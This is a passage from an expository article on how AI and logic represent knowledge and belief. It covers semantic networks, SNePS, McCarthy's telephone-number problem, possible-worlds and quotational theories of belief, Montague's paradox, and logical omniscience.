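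A rival theory held that people classify things by comparing features. To decide whether an Airedale is an animal, they check whether it has the features they associate with animals, such as moving and breathing. Typical members resemble the category more closely, so they should be quicker to classify, as many experiments have found. Such a theory could even predict that people confirm "a penguin is an animal" faster than "a penguin is a bird", although *bird* is nearer to *penguin* in the hierarchy.

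Familiarity may matter too, but the evidence is less clear. Some psychologists argued that it accounts for part of the original effect. Hampton (1997) compared the times people took to classify 531 words from 12 categories. A word's typicality and how often people offered it as an example of its category both predicted the time, but its familiarity did not.

More than forty years after the original experiment, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, tried to remove such differences by teaching people invented material. In their first experiment, people studied coloured shapes whose features formed a hidden hierarchy, then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". In two others, they learned nested categories of artificial bugs and a tree of invented categories. None of these three experiments produced the results the hierarchical theory predicted. In a fourth,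 people memorised the hierarchy as pairs of invented category names, and more distant pairs did take longer, as predicted. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason along it, but find this difficult and avoid doing so whenever possible.

They also give a case in which people surely do reason by chaining. If a friend has a new kind of dog called a muffelet, you can infer at once that muffelets have four legs and breathe, even though you have never met one. For familiar animals, people may instead have stored such facts directly, or may judge by resemblance. Networks like Quillian's are therefore a better model of how people extend beliefs to new cases than of how they recall old ones. Yet nearly all the psychology textbooks from 1972 to 2010 that Murphy and colleagues surveyed included a diagram like the one from 1969.

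### What a link means

A diagram's meaning depends on what its arrows mean, and designers often left readers to work this out. Woods (1975) thought semantic networks were promising but poorly understood, and complained in *What's in a Link* that there was no "theory" of them.

One of Woods's examples is a node with two links, one to *telephone* as its more general concept and one to *black* as a modifier. The node could represent the concept of a black telephone, or it could equally assert that telephones are black, without specifying whether all or only some are. Only the assertion can be true or false, so a program needs to know which reading is intended before it can draw conclusions.

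The same trouble arises with individual links. Designers commonly described a person with links such as HEIGHT, where a link from John to "6 feet" means that the height of John is 6 feet. Many also drew a HIT link from John to Mary to record that John hit Mary, although "the hit of John is Mary" makes no sense. A program that treats the two links alike will go wrong. Even HEIGHT becomes unclear when a designer wants to record that John is taller than Sue. The link then has to lead to a node that stands for John's height, whatever it may be, and the designer has to relate this node to another for Sue's height.

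Woods also described a program by Robert Lindsay that stored families as sets of parents and children and derived other relations from them. Given that Harry was John's uncle, the program could not determine whether to record Harry as a brother of John's father or of John's mother. The predicate calculus can record such partial knowledge with "or", but Lindsay's network had no equivalent.

By contrast, the definition of truth in the predicate calculus already fixes what ∀ and → contribute to a formula, so a designer has to interpret only the names and predicates. In many networks, the designer also has to explain what the arrows between nodes mean. Until someone does, readers can interpret the same diagram differently, and no one can say whether a program that uses it is doing so correctly.

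Woods later extended the argument to tables, records and frames in *Meaning and Links*. Marvin Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* introduced frames, which are large chunks of knowledge with slots that are normally already filled with default values. A frame for canaries might have a slot for the more general kind, filled with *bird*, and a slot for colour, filled with *yellow*. According to *Frame-Based Systems*, a frame's meaning originally depended only on what programs did with it. Patrick Hayes argued in "The Logic of Frames" that most of the notation was a new way of writing parts of first-order logic. For example, the canary frame's two slots can be written as formulas 2 and 3.

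Formula 3 does not capture the word "default", because a white canary contradicts the formula but does not refute the expectation that canaries are yellow unless one learns otherwise. Later researchers therefore needed logics that let a system withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. Sowa, in *Semantic Networks*, traces another line of work from Woods's paper to a system called KL-ONE and then to the description logics, which are languages for defining concepts and relating them to one another.

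### What a network adds

If most of a network translates into formulas, the reason to use one is speed. Bar-Hillel had objected that McCarthy's machine would have to find a few relevant facts among millions. A network makes this search faster by keeping facts that tend to be relevant together near one another. Everything stored about Tweety is one step from the Tweety node, so the program can find it without searching through facts about telephones.

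A list of formulas can have this advantage too if an index files each formula under the names and predicates it contains. Woods described this indexed list as the alternative to a network. Networks were meant to be a single structure that both stated the facts and made the right ones easy to reach, a hope Woods called an article of faith. Closeness in a network is also a poor guide to relevance when a node has many links, since one step down from *animal* may lead to every kind of animal the system knows.

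Closeness in the network isn't determined by content either. A designer who adds a direct link from *tweety* to *animal* shortens the path without adding anything the formulas did not already entail. Some entailments don't correspond to any path. For example, the puzzle of the three blocks requires reasoning by cases, which no chain of links from one block to another supplies. A network can be useful whether or not a symbol gets its meaning from its place in a web of inferences, as some philosophers hold.

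### Propositions as nodes

In the Tweety graph, every node stands for a thing, a kind or a property, and a proposition appears only as an arrow. Drawing an arrow asserts the proposition, so the graph cannot represent the proposition that Tweety is a canary without treating it as true. Woods insisted that networks must be able to represent a proposition without asserting it. People often need to do so, for instance when they wonder whether something is true or report what someone else thinks.

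Woods's discussion of selling pointed to a solution, which is to create a node for each particular sale. If John sold Mary a book, the node would link to the concept of selling, to John as seller, to Mary as recipient and to the book. Woods called these links structural. Together they define what the node stands for, and no single link is an assertion. Schubert (1976), in *Extending the expressive power of semantic networks*, notes that when a network has nodes for whole propositions, operators such as "knows that" can apply to them.

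SNePS, a system that Stuart Shapiro and colleagues developed at the State University of New York at Buffalo, applies this idea throughout. Every proposition is a node, and the system keeps a separate record of which propositions it takes to be true. Here is how such a network could represent Mary's belief that Tweety is a canary:

```
m2  [asserted]
 |-- agent ----> mary
 |-- attitude -> believes
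 |-- object ---> m1  [not asserted]
                  |-- member -> tweety
                  |-- class --> canary
```

The system asserts that Mary believes that Tweety is a canary, but it neither asserts nor denies that Tweety is one. It could even assert the negation of m1, the content of Mary's belief, without contradicting itself. Changing *believes* to *fears* changes Mary's attitude but not its content.

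This also removes the grammatical obstacle to writing Believes(mary, Canary(tweety)), because in SNePS Canary(tweety) is the name of a proposition. Asserting that proposition is a separate step.

SNePS combines chaining with the network. It can apply rules as an inference engine does, and a designer can also specify that the system may infer a direct link between two nodes joined by a certain kind of path. If it derives Breathes(tweety) and a user has entered ¬Breathes(tweety), it detects the contradiction, asks the user which of the underlying assumptions to give up and, like Doyle's system, withdraws whatever depended on that assumption. Until then, it does not draw arbitrary conclusions from the contradiction, because in its logic a contradiction does not entail everything.

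Its nodes stand for things as some agent thinks of them, so two nodes can stand for the same bird. Suppose Tweety won first prize at the village show and Mary has not heard. A program that replaced *tweety* in m1 with a name for the prize-winner would attribute to Mary a belief she may not have.

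## How can logic state what someone believes without licensing false conclusions?

If Tweety is the prize-winner and Tweety is in cage 7, then the prize-winner is in cage 7. The predicate calculus always allows one name to be replaced with another name for the same thing. A designer who wants to record what Mary believes needs some way to prevent this within her beliefs, because she may not know that Tweety is the prize-winner. Frege discussed the problem in 1892. McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, put it in terms of telephone numbers, because a program that needs to telephone someone has to reason about who knows the number.

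### Two people with one number

Suppose that Mike and Mary share a telephone, whose number is 333-3333. Pat knows Mike's number and has just dialled it, but does not know that it is also Mary's. A designer might write:

telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)

Dialled(pat, telephone(mike))

Knows(pat, telephone(mike))

The expression telephone(mike) is a compound name for whatever number Mike has. The rule of substitution of equals lets a program replace one side of an equation with the other in any formula. Applying it to the second formula gives Dialled(pat, telephone(mary)), which is true, since Pat dialled Mary's number without realising it. Applying it to the third gives Knows(pat, telephone(mary)), which is false.

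The rule is sound. In the predicate calculus, the truth of a formula depends only on which objects its names stand for, so Knows(pat, telephone(mike)) relates Pat to the number 333-3333, however anyone describes it. The mistake is using this formula to represent what Pat knows.

Frege held that a phrase has both a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, which is roughly a way of presenting that thing. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, so someone can consistently believe that the Evening Star is a planet and the Morning Star is not. According to Frege, "Mike's number" stands for the number in "Pat dialled Mike's number", but for the phrase's ordinary sense in "Pat knows Mike's number". Philosophers call the position after "knows" an opaque context, because replacing one name of a thing with another there can change whether the whole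 sentence is true. Verbs such as "believe", "want" and "fear" also create opaque contexts.

Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, finds it unsatisfying to forbid substitution after "knows" and "believes", because a ban does not explain why substitution fails. A ban also doesn't determine which conclusions a program should draw, and a good notation should get cases like the following right. If Pat knows Mike's number and finds out that Mary has the same one, Pat can work out Mary's. If Pat knows that Mike's number is 333-3333 and knows how to use a telephone, Pat knows how to dial it. But if Pat knows only that Mike and Mary have the same number, Pat can't dial either person's number.

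### Possible worlds

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a logic of knowledge and belief based on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. What Pat knows rules out some worlds and leaves others open. Pat knows that something is so if it is so in every world left open. The notation adds a modal operator, Kₚ, which goes in front of a whole sentence and means "Pat knows that". Two of the worlds that Pat's knowledge leaves open might be these:

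| World | Mike's number | Mary's number |
|---|---|---|
| the actual world | 333-3333 | 333-3333 |
| another world | 333-3333 | 555-0100 |

Mike's number is 333-3333 in both worlds, and in any others that Pat's knowledge leaves open, so Kₚ(telephone(mike) = 333-3333) is true. Mary's number differs between them, so Kₚ(telephone(mary) = 333-3333) is false. The equation telephone(mike) = telephone(mary) holds in the actual world but not in the other, so it does not justify replacing telephone(mike) with telephone(mary) inside Kₚ.

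Moore adopted this approach in a doctoral thesis and connected it with action. To know what Mike's number is, on Moore's account, is for one and the same number to be Mike's in every world left open:

∃x Kₚ(telephone(mike) = x)

If Pat finds out that the two numbers are the same, that rules out the second world in the table, so Pat knows Mary's number too. If Pat knows only that they are the same, both numbers vary together from world to world, so Pat knows neither. Moore also assumes that one must know what a number is to dial it, which gives the right answers about dialling.

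The possible-worlds approach solves the substitution problem for Mike's and Mary's numbers, which merely happen to be the same, but not for expressions that stand for the same thing in every world. In Haas's example, Mary's number is 5766, and someone knows only that it equals six times thirty-one squared. That product is 5766 in all possible worlds, so on Moore's account this person already knows what Mary's number is. Most of us would say that they still have to do the arithmetic. For a similar reason, the theory implies that people believe everything their beliefs entail.

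Haas also doubted that the possible worlds compatible with what someone knows could determine whether they know what or where a thing is. Suppose you and John are lost in a strange city, and he asks whether you know where you are. You say no. You then telephone Mary, who asks whether you know where John is, and you say yes, he is right here. Both answers are correct, although you learned nothing about the city between giving them. They differ because John wanted directions back to the hotel, while Mary wanted to speak to John.

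The notation also cannot express some beliefs, because an operator applies to a sentence, never to a variable that ranges over beliefs. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, gives the example of one agent believing that it knows everything a second agent knows. The usual modal logics have no formula for this.

### Quoted sentences

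By the early 1980s Moore had given up possible worlds as an account of belief. In *Computational Models Of Beliefs and The Semantics Of Belief-Sentences*, Moore and Hendrix (1982) based their account on computational models of the psychology of belief. They blamed the difficulties of rival accounts on mistakenly treating what makes a sentence true as the same thing as what a competent speaker knows about its meaning.

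Haas worked out a theory of this kind for an imaginary robot whose beliefs are sentences in its memory. To believe that snow is white is to have the sentence White(snow) there. The robot records the same belief of John's by naming the sentence:

Believes(john, "White(snow)")

A quoted sentence is an object like any other, so this formula is grammatical in the predicate calculus. Equal terms cannot be substituted for each other inside the quotation marks. Quine illustrates the same effect with the painter Barbarelli, who was called Giorgione, roughly "Big George", because of his size. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but replacing "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli" makes it false. Likewise, "telephone(mike) = 333-3333" and "telephone(mary) = 333-3333" are different sentences, and Pat may have only one of them in memory.

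Ordinary quotation marks block too much, however. Suppose the robot tries to record that John knows what Mary's number is, without knowing the number itself:

∃n (Numeral(n) ∧ Knows(john, "telephone(mary) = n"))

The n inside the quotation marks is just a letter, so the quantifier has no effect on it. Haas's solution was to quote each symbol separately. The symbol 'mary names the word *mary*, and 'telephone stands for a function that takes an expression and returns a longer one, with *telephone* at the front. An n with no quotation mark remains a variable:

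∃n (Numeral(n) ∧ Knows(john, '=('telephone('mary), n)))

If n is the numeral 5766, the second argument of *Knows* stands for the sentence telephone(mary) = 5766. So John knows Mary's number if he knows a sentence of this form for some numeral n. "Six times thirty-one squared" is not a numeral, so knowing only that her number equals six times thirty-one squared is not enough.

The condition also fits what a robot needs to act. Before Haas's robot can dial a number, it has to find a sentence of the right form in its memory and copy the numeral into its dialling routine. If the sentence is there but the robot can't retrieve it, it can't make the call, much as a person can't dial a number they know but have temporarily forgotten. A designer could require a different kind of expression for other purposes, perhaps a street name for finding the way back to the hotel, or just "right here" for passing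 someone the telephone.

Quotation solves the substitution problem, because a program can't swap two expressions inside a quoted belief merely because they stand for the same thing. But it separates beliefs that we would normally count as one. Someone who believes that Mary's number is the same as Mike's surely believes that Mike's is the same as Mary's, but these are two sentences, and the second is not in memory until the believer infers it. Haas also assumes that all people and robots have the same internal language. Without that assumption, a robot would need to translate other agents' beliefs into its own language. A good translation preserves content, but a theory that identifies content with a sentence can't explain what is preserved when the sentence changes.

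### Concepts as objects

McCarthy's solution keeps the predicate calculus unchanged, including the rule of substitution, and adds concepts to the objects that formulas can be about. Besides Mike, there is a concept of Mike, which plays the role of Frege's sense. In McCarthy's notation, unlike in the earlier examples, names, variables and functions that start with a capital letter stand for concepts.

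| Expression | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| mike | Mike, the man |
| Mike | the concept of Mike |
| telephone(mike) | Mike's telephone number |
| Telephone(Mike) | the concept of Mike's telephone number |
| Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)) | the proposition that Pat knows Mike's telephone number |

To assert the proposition in the last row, a designer writes true(Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))). A function called *denot* leads from each concept to the thing it is a concept of, so that denot(Mike) = mike and denot(Telephone(Mike)) = telephone(mike). The fact that Mike and Mary share a number becomes:

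denot(Telephone(Mike)) = denot(Telephone(Mary))

Even if Mike and Mary have the same telephone number, it does not follow that the concepts Telephone(Mike) and Telephone(Mary) are equal, just as two people with the same mother need not be the same person. The program can still replace equals with equals anywhere, but it has no equation that would turn Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)) into Know(Pat, Telephone(Mary)). To reach that conclusion, it needs the premise that Pat knows the numbers are equal, true(K(Pat, Equal(Telephone(Mary), Telephone(Mike)))), together with axioms about how people reason. Here K stands for knowing that something is so, and Know for knowing what something is.

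The notation can also specify exactly where opacity occurs. Under one axiom, if two concepts of a person denote the same person, putting either one in the first place of *Know* gives propositions with the same truth value. For example, if Pat is the postman and Pat knows Mike's number, then the postman knows Mike's number. There is no such axiom for the second place, so that place can be opaque.

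Because propositions are objects, Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))) is also grammatical and denotes the proposition that Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number. McCarthy gave axioms from which a program could prove in about fifteen steps that, if Pat knows Mike's number and wants Joe to know it, Joe will know it. He thought that a person who wants someone else to know something instead applies a general rule about telling people things, without deriving the rule each time.

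One drawback of McCarthy's solution is that the language needs a second set of logical words for building propositions, such as *And*, *Not* and *Equal*, each with its own axioms. McCarthy also declined to explain what a concept is, and accepted that this could leave some readers "nervous".

The biggest gap is that the theory does not determine when two concepts are the same. For example, it leaves open whether the proposition that it is not the case that it is not raining is the same as the proposition that it is raining, or whether the two merely agree in truth value. McCarthy thought that neither ordinary usage nor usefulness in AI was likely to settle the question, so both choices needed study. He also considered a proposal, which he traced to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that two concepts are the same exactly when the things they denote are necessarily equal. Under this proposal, the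 concept of 5766 and the concept of six times thirty-one squared are identical, so the ordinary rule of substitution again produces Haas's false conclusion.

The three notations therefore differ in which swaps they allow inside a belief:

| Expressions to swap | Possible worlds | Quotation | McCarthy's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike's number" and "Mary's number" | no | no | no |
| "5766" and "six times thirty-one squared" | yes | no | depends on the axioms |
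| "Mike's number is Mary's" and "Mary's number is Mike's" | yes | no | depends on the axioms |

Most of us would answer "no" to the first two rows and "yes" to the last. Possible-worlds semantics gets the second row wrong, and quotation gets the last row wrong. With McCarthy's concepts, a designer can get all three right, but only by deciding case by case which concepts to treat as the same. So McCarthy's theory solves the telephone problem but leaves the general problem to be solved in the axioms.

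### Separate nodes in SNePS

SNePS reverses the default. In the predicate calculus substitution is always allowed, whereas in SNePS it is never allowed unless a rule permits it. Mike's number and Mary's number have separate nodes, and a further proposition records that the two nodes stand for one thing. A set of SNePS formulas entitled *McCarthy's Telephone Number Problem* declares the relation of dialling "transparent" and adds a general rule, which in the notation used here is:

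∀R (Transparent(R) → ∀a ∀x ∀y ((R(a, x) ∧ Same(x, y)) → R(a, y)))

Given that Pat dialled Mike's number, and that Mary has the same number, the program infers that Pat dialled Mary's. It does not infer that Pat knows Mary's number from the fact that Pat knows Mike's, because nobody has declared knowing transparent. A designer has to classify every relation in this way, but forgetting one does less damage than it would in the predicate calculus, because the program misses a true conclusion instead of drawing a false one.

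Rapaport (1986), in *Logical Foundations for Belief Representation*, argues that McCarthy mixes concepts and things. Rapaport holds that a model of a mind can contain only concepts, as a SNePS network does. This approach also raises the question of sameness, because someone must decide when two descriptions need separate nodes.

### Kepler and the number of planets

Sometimes we want to report a belief without using the believer's own description. Philosophers distinguish beliefs de dicto, about what a statement says, from beliefs de re, about a thing. Suppose Ralph sees the janitor stealing government documents and concludes that the janitor is a spy. Unknown to Ralph, the janitor has just won the lottery. Ralph believes de dicto that the janitor is a spy. He also believes de re, of the lottery winner, that he is a spy, although Ralph would deny that the lottery winner is a spy if asked.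 We can therefore replace "the janitor" with "the lottery winner" in the de re report, but doing so in the de dicto report gives a false conclusion. Rapaport, who gives this example, thinks these are two ways of reporting a belief, not two kinds of believing. A de re report leaves out how Ralph thinks of the man, which we often need to know to predict what Ralph will do.

McCarthy's notation can express both readings of "Kepler knew that the number of planets is composite". A composite number is one, such as six or nine, that is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Astronomers counted nine planets when McCarthy was writing. The de dicto reading is:

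true(Knew(Kepler, Composite(Number(Planets))))

This is false, because Kepler did not know how many planets there were. (He thought there were six. Six is composite as well, so he may have believed that the number of planets was composite, but a belief that rests on a wrong count is not knowledge.) The de re reading is true:

true(Knew(Kepler, Composite(Concept1(denot(Number(Planets))))))

The innermost term, Number(Planets), is the concept of the number of planets. The function *denot* maps this concept to the number nine, and *Concept1* maps nine to a standard concept of nine. The whole formula therefore means that Kepler knew that nine is composite, which is true. Astronomers now count eight planets, but eight is also composite, so the example still works.

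Modal notation marks the same difference by the position of a quantifier. If K means "Kepler knew that", then K(Composite(number(planets))) is the de dicto reading, and ∃x (x = number(planets) ∧ K(Composite(x))) is the de re reading.

Numbers make this look easier than it is, because each number has an obvious standard concept and people do not. In a famous example of Quine's, Ralph sees a man called Ortcutt skulking about and concludes that he is a spy. Ralph also sees Ortcutt on the beach, does not recognise him, and believes that the man on the beach is no spy. McCarthy gives Ralph two concepts, P1 and P2, that both denote Ortcutt:

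true(Believe(Ralph, Isspy(P1)))

true(Believe(Ralph, Not(Isspy(P2))))

These formulas are consistent, and they let a program predict that Ralph will be wary of the skulking man and relaxed about the man on the beach. Whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy depends on which of Ralph's concepts of Ortcutt count. If Ralph has to apply the belief to all of them, he believes of Ortcutt neither that he is a spy nor that he is not. McCarthy admitted that this was a tenuous analysis of the English sentence, but thought it adequate for drawing correct conclusions about Ralph's actions.

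### "He himself"

Representing a belief about oneself takes more than choosing the right description of the believer. Rapaport imagines that John has just become the editor of the journal *Cognitive Science*, a well-paid job, but that nobody has told him. John believes that the editor is rich. He has lost a lot of money on the stock market, so he believes that he himself is not rich. A program that replaced "he himself" with "the editor" would wrongly conclude that John believes the editor is not rich. Replacing it with "John" is also unsafe, since John might have amnesia and not know his own name.

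A belief about oneself can lead to different actions than a belief about whoever fits a description. Suppose that Mary is the tallest woman in Muir Woods, a forest in California, and a large tree is falling towards her. If she believes only that the tree will hit the tallest woman in the forest, she may look around for the person in danger. She will jump aside only if she believes that she herself is about to be hit. Even an accurate description of the person in danger will not make her jump unless she believes that she herself fits it.

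The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda studied this use of "he himself" from the 1960s on and called such expressions quasi-indicators. John would express his belief with "I", but someone else reporting it can't use "I" without changing the subject. Rapaport found that almost no AI system of the time could represent the difference between "John believes that he himself is rich" and "John believes that John is rich". An earlier SNePS design used a single node for both John and "he himself", so the program treated the two sentences as one proposition. When it had one, it retrieved the other without applying any rule that a designer could correct.

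Rapaport's solution is to give John's idea of himself its own node inside John's beliefs, and to mark it with a special link called EGO. John's believing that he himself is rich then looks like this:

```
b1  [asserted]
 |-- agent ----> john
 |-- attitude -> believes
 |-- object ---> p1  [not asserted]
                  |-- ego ------> self1

b2  [asserted]
 |-- agent ----> john
 |-- attitude -> believes
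 |-- object ---> p2  [not asserted]
                  |-- object ---> self1
                  |-- property -> rich
```

The node *john* is the system's idea of John, and *self1* is the system's representation of John's idea of himself. The proposition p1 is roughly what John would express by saying "this is me". If John finds out that he is the editor, the system can record that he takes *self1* and his node for the editor to be the same, and then conclude that he believes that he himself is rich.

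The same distinction affects rules about beliefs about beliefs. Kurt Konolige, another AI researcher, suggested that if an agent S believes something, then S believes that S believes it. Rapaport objects that S might not know that he is S, so the rule should conclude only that S believes that he himself believes it.

The EGO link prevents false conclusions, but a label does not by itself make a belief first-personal. A program will predict that Mary jumps aside only if its rules about action treat the marked node differently from nodes for other people.

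### A sentence that no one can know

Quotation and McCarthy's concepts let variables range over what people believe, so a designer can write that Mary has a false belief as ∃x (Believes(mary, x) ∧ ¬True(x)). Perlis, in *Languages with Self Reference II*, argues that any reasoner with common sense must be able to represent that it has a false belief. Haas adds that ordinary beliefs can be about themselves. For example, someone may notice that they never forget anything that interests them strongly, and this belief may itself interest them strongly. Haas rejected Konolige's hierarchy of languages, in which each language could describe only the sentences of those below it, because it has no place for such a belief.

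In 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that the extra freedom leads to contradiction. Let K be a predicate of sentences that means "Pat knows", and let the corner marks ⌜ and ⌝ work like quotation marks. Bolander gives the principles about knowledge in roughly this form:

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| What Pat knows is true. | K(⌜S⌝) → S |
| Pat knows this about each sentence. | K(⌜K(⌜S⌝) → S⌝) |
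| Pat's knowledge is closed under modus ponens. | K(⌜S → R⌝) → (K(⌜S⌝) → K(⌜R⌝)) |
| Pat knows every theorem of arithmetic. | K(⌜S⌝), for each theorem S |

Arithmetic matters because it makes self-reference possible. If we give each formula a code number, then formulas about numbers can serve as formulas about formulas. Using a technique that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel, we can construct a sentence D that is provably true if and only if Pat does not know D. The contradiction then follows in a few steps:

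1. Arithmetic proves D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝).
2. It therefore also proves (K(⌜D⌝) → D) → D. To see why, suppose that if Pat knows D, then D is true. Either Pat knows D, and D is true by this supposition, or Pat does not know D, and D is true by step 1.
3. Since Pat knows the theorems of arithmetic, Pat knows the formula in step 2.
4. By the second principle, Pat also knows K(⌜D⌝) → D.
5. By modus ponens, Pat knows D.
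6. What Pat knows is true, so D is true.
7. But by step 1, if D is true, Pat does not know it. This contradicts step 5.

Beliefs can be false, so we have to drop the first principle if we read K as "Pat believes". Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a contradiction still follows if we assume instead that whenever Pat believes something, she believes that she believes it, and that she never believes a contradiction. Steps 1 to 5 do not use the first principle, so Pat believes D, and therefore believes that she believes D. Arithmetic proves that if she believes D, then D is false, and she believes that too. So she also believes that D is false, which violates the assumption that she never believes a contradiction.

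The second principle may be the least plausible of Thomason's assumptions. It now means that, for every sentence, Pat believes that if she believes it, it is true. Someone who suspects that a few of their beliefs are mistaken might hesitate to accept this for every sentence.

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque replied in 1988 that we can keep all of these principles if we apply them only to certain sentences, which they called regular. A sentence is regular if K never applies directly to a variable, but only to the quotation of a formula that is itself regular. "Pat knows what Mike's number is" passes the test:

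∃x K(⌜telephone(mike) = x⌝)

The sentence D fails this test because it puts a variable directly after K. D needs the variable because, to refer to itself, it has to describe a sentence by its code number and then state that Pat does not know the sentence that fits the description.

Des Rivières and Levesque proved that the restricted principles are consistent by translating from a modal logic. Bolander's proof shows more directly why the restriction works. Each regular sentence contains only finitely many layers of quotation. We can therefore settle which sentences without K are true, then which sentences with one layer are true, and so on, letting K apply at each stage to exactly the true ones. This gives us an agent who knows every true regular sentence and no false one. All the principles hold for this agent, so they can't contradict one another. The procedure doesn't work for D because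 its layers of quotation never end.

The restriction excludes some ordinary sentences, such as Bolander's example that a user believes that a system utters only what it believes. This sentence applies "believes" to a variable that ranges over whatever the system might utter. In 1998 Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the safe set to cover such cases, provided that the variable ranges only over a limited set of sentences. In Bolander's version of their proof, these are the regular sentences. The user can then believe that the system utters only what it believes, as long as this belief doesn't cover utterances like D.

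Modal operators avoid the paradox only because they can't express D. Perlis argues that they are no safer than predicates once they have the same means of self-reference. McCarthy suspected that concepts might have the same problem, and hoped that restricting the axioms about knowledge of knowledge would prevent it. He expected the restrictions to be somewhat unintuitive, like those mathematicians accept to avoid paradoxes about sets.

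According to *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* (Laan, 2025), many philosophers took Montague's result to show that predicates of sentences are unsuitable for this purpose, and operators remain by far the most widely used. Laan thinks these philosophers abandoned predicates too quickly. Operators can't express common philosophical claims such as "every analytic truth is necessary", where an analytic truth is one that holds by virtue of meaning. The philosopher Johannes Stern has shown that predicates can keep many principles of modal logic if we restrict how names of sentences are built.

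A more realistic account of how much people infer would not by itself remove the contradiction. No real person knows every theorem of arithmetic or draws every conclusion that modus ponens allows, but the derivation needs only one theorem, the formula in step 2, and one use of modus ponens. A patient reader can manage both.

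## Must a system believe, or want, everything that follows from its beliefs and wants?

Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with a conversation between two chess programs. The first asks the second whether it knows the rules of chess, and it does. The first remarks that the second must then know whether White has a forced win from the opening position. The second reflects and agrees, and they decide there is no reason to play.

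The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but no foreseeable computer could search all the possible games to find out. Both programs wrongly conclude that they know the answer because it follows from what they know. The possible-worlds account, which explained how Pat could know Mike's number without knowing Mary's, likewise implies that every believer knows whatever follows from what they know. Researchers call this logical omniscience.

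### Why the definition has this result

Ruth is on a bus to the museum. She believes that today is Tuesday, and she has believed for years that if it is Tuesday, the museum is closed. But she has not concluded that the museum is closed today. Her two beliefs can be written as the formulas Tuesday and Tuesday → Closed.

On the possible-worlds account, Ruth believes whatever is true in every world that her beliefs leave open. It follows that she believes the museum is closed:

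1. Take any world that Ruth's beliefs leave open.
2. Ruth believes Tuesday, so Tuesday is true in that world.
3. She believes Tuesday → Closed, so that is true there too.
4. If a conditional and its first part are both true, its second part is true. So Closed is true in that world.
5. This holds for any world that her beliefs leave open, so by the definition Ruth believes Closed.

The same argument works for any entailment, however Ruth reasons and however long the shortest proof, because the conclusion is true in every world where the premises are true. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic therefore believes every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of. Even a person with no opinions would believe that it is either raining or not raining, since that is true in all worlds.

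To avoid the conclusion, one has to change the definition, because the argument holds whichever worlds one chooses.

Possible-worlds logics assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, note that these logics have been useful in security, game theory and the study of computer networks despite this assumption, but they also give cases where it spoils the analysis. For example, a cryptographer may want to show that an eavesdropper cannot read a message because doing so would require factoring a very large number. In a possible-worlds model, an eavesdropper who knows the number and the rules of multiplication already knows the factors.

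### One contradiction and every belief

Ruth also believes that her only spare key is under the doormat, and that her neighbour has had it since last week. The two beliefs come to mind on different occasions, so she has never noticed that they conflict. No possible world makes both true, so no world is compatible with everything she believes.

This is a serious problem for the definition. "The moon is a box in every world that Ruth's beliefs leave open" is now true, for the same reason that "all my yachts are blue" is true when said by someone who has no yachts. So, by the definition, Ruth believes that the moon is a box, and everything else as well. Newell's point about knowledge bases was that every formula can be derived from a contradiction, but here Ruth gets all these beliefs without deriving anything.

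Logicians can prevent this by requiring that every believer's beliefs leave at least one world open. Halpern and Pucella describe logics with and without this requirement. With it, nobody believes everything, but only because nobody has contradictory beliefs, and so the logic cannot describe Ruth at all. (Birnbaum's complaint that inconsistent beliefs have no model, meaning no interpretation on which all of them are true, concerns the same kind of case.)

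One of the logics in Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) can describe Ruth. It treats a believer as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. Ruth believes something if at least one of her clusters leaves open only worlds where it is true. In one cluster the key is under the mat, and in another the neighbour has it. No cluster contains both beliefs, so she does not believe that the moon is a box, even though this follows from the two beliefs together.

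Clusters can also explain the bus journey, if Ruth's belief about what day it is and her belief about Tuesdays are in different clusters. But the account still implies that she believes everything that follows from the beliefs within a single cluster. If she learned the rules of chess in one sitting and stored them in one cluster, it implies that she knows whether White can force a win.

### Explicit and implicit belief

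In 1984 Levesque proposed that "believes" has two senses. An agent actually holds a fairly small set of explicit beliefs. Its implicit beliefs are infinite in number and include all the logical consequences of the explicit ones. Ruth believes explicitly that today is Tuesday and only implicitly that the museum is closed.

Implicit belief keeps the possible-worlds definition, which is harmless when read as a description of what the world would be like if the explicit beliefs were true. The perfect version of ASK that Levesque and Brachman described reports implicit beliefs in this sense. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced worlds with "situations", in which a sentence may be true, false, neither or both. Ruth can then believe Tuesday and Tuesday → Closed without believing Closed, provided that her beliefs leave open a situation in which Tuesday is both true and false and Closed is not true.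 Tuesday → Closed is true in that situation because it amounts to "not Tuesday, or closed", and "not Tuesday" is true.

This gives the right answer for a strange reason, since Ruth's trouble is that she hasn't thought about the matter, not that she suspects today might be both Tuesday and not Tuesday.

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, object more generally that many logics of this type turn believers into perfect reasoners in a weaker logic, which often loses inferences that everybody makes. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs also believes that Fido is a dog. Levesque's situations block both this inference and Ruth's, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise, because the two have exactly the same form once we apply the general statement about terriers to Fido. People make one without noticing and can miss the other,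 so no rule based only on logical form can get both cases right.

### Awareness

Another logic in Fagin and Halpern's paper adds a condition to the possible-worlds definition. A sentence must be true in every open world, and the agent must also be aware of it. The designer attaches an awareness set of sentences to each world, and the agent explicitly believes only the implicit beliefs in that set. If Ruth's set contains Dog(fido) but not Closed, the logic treats both cases correctly.

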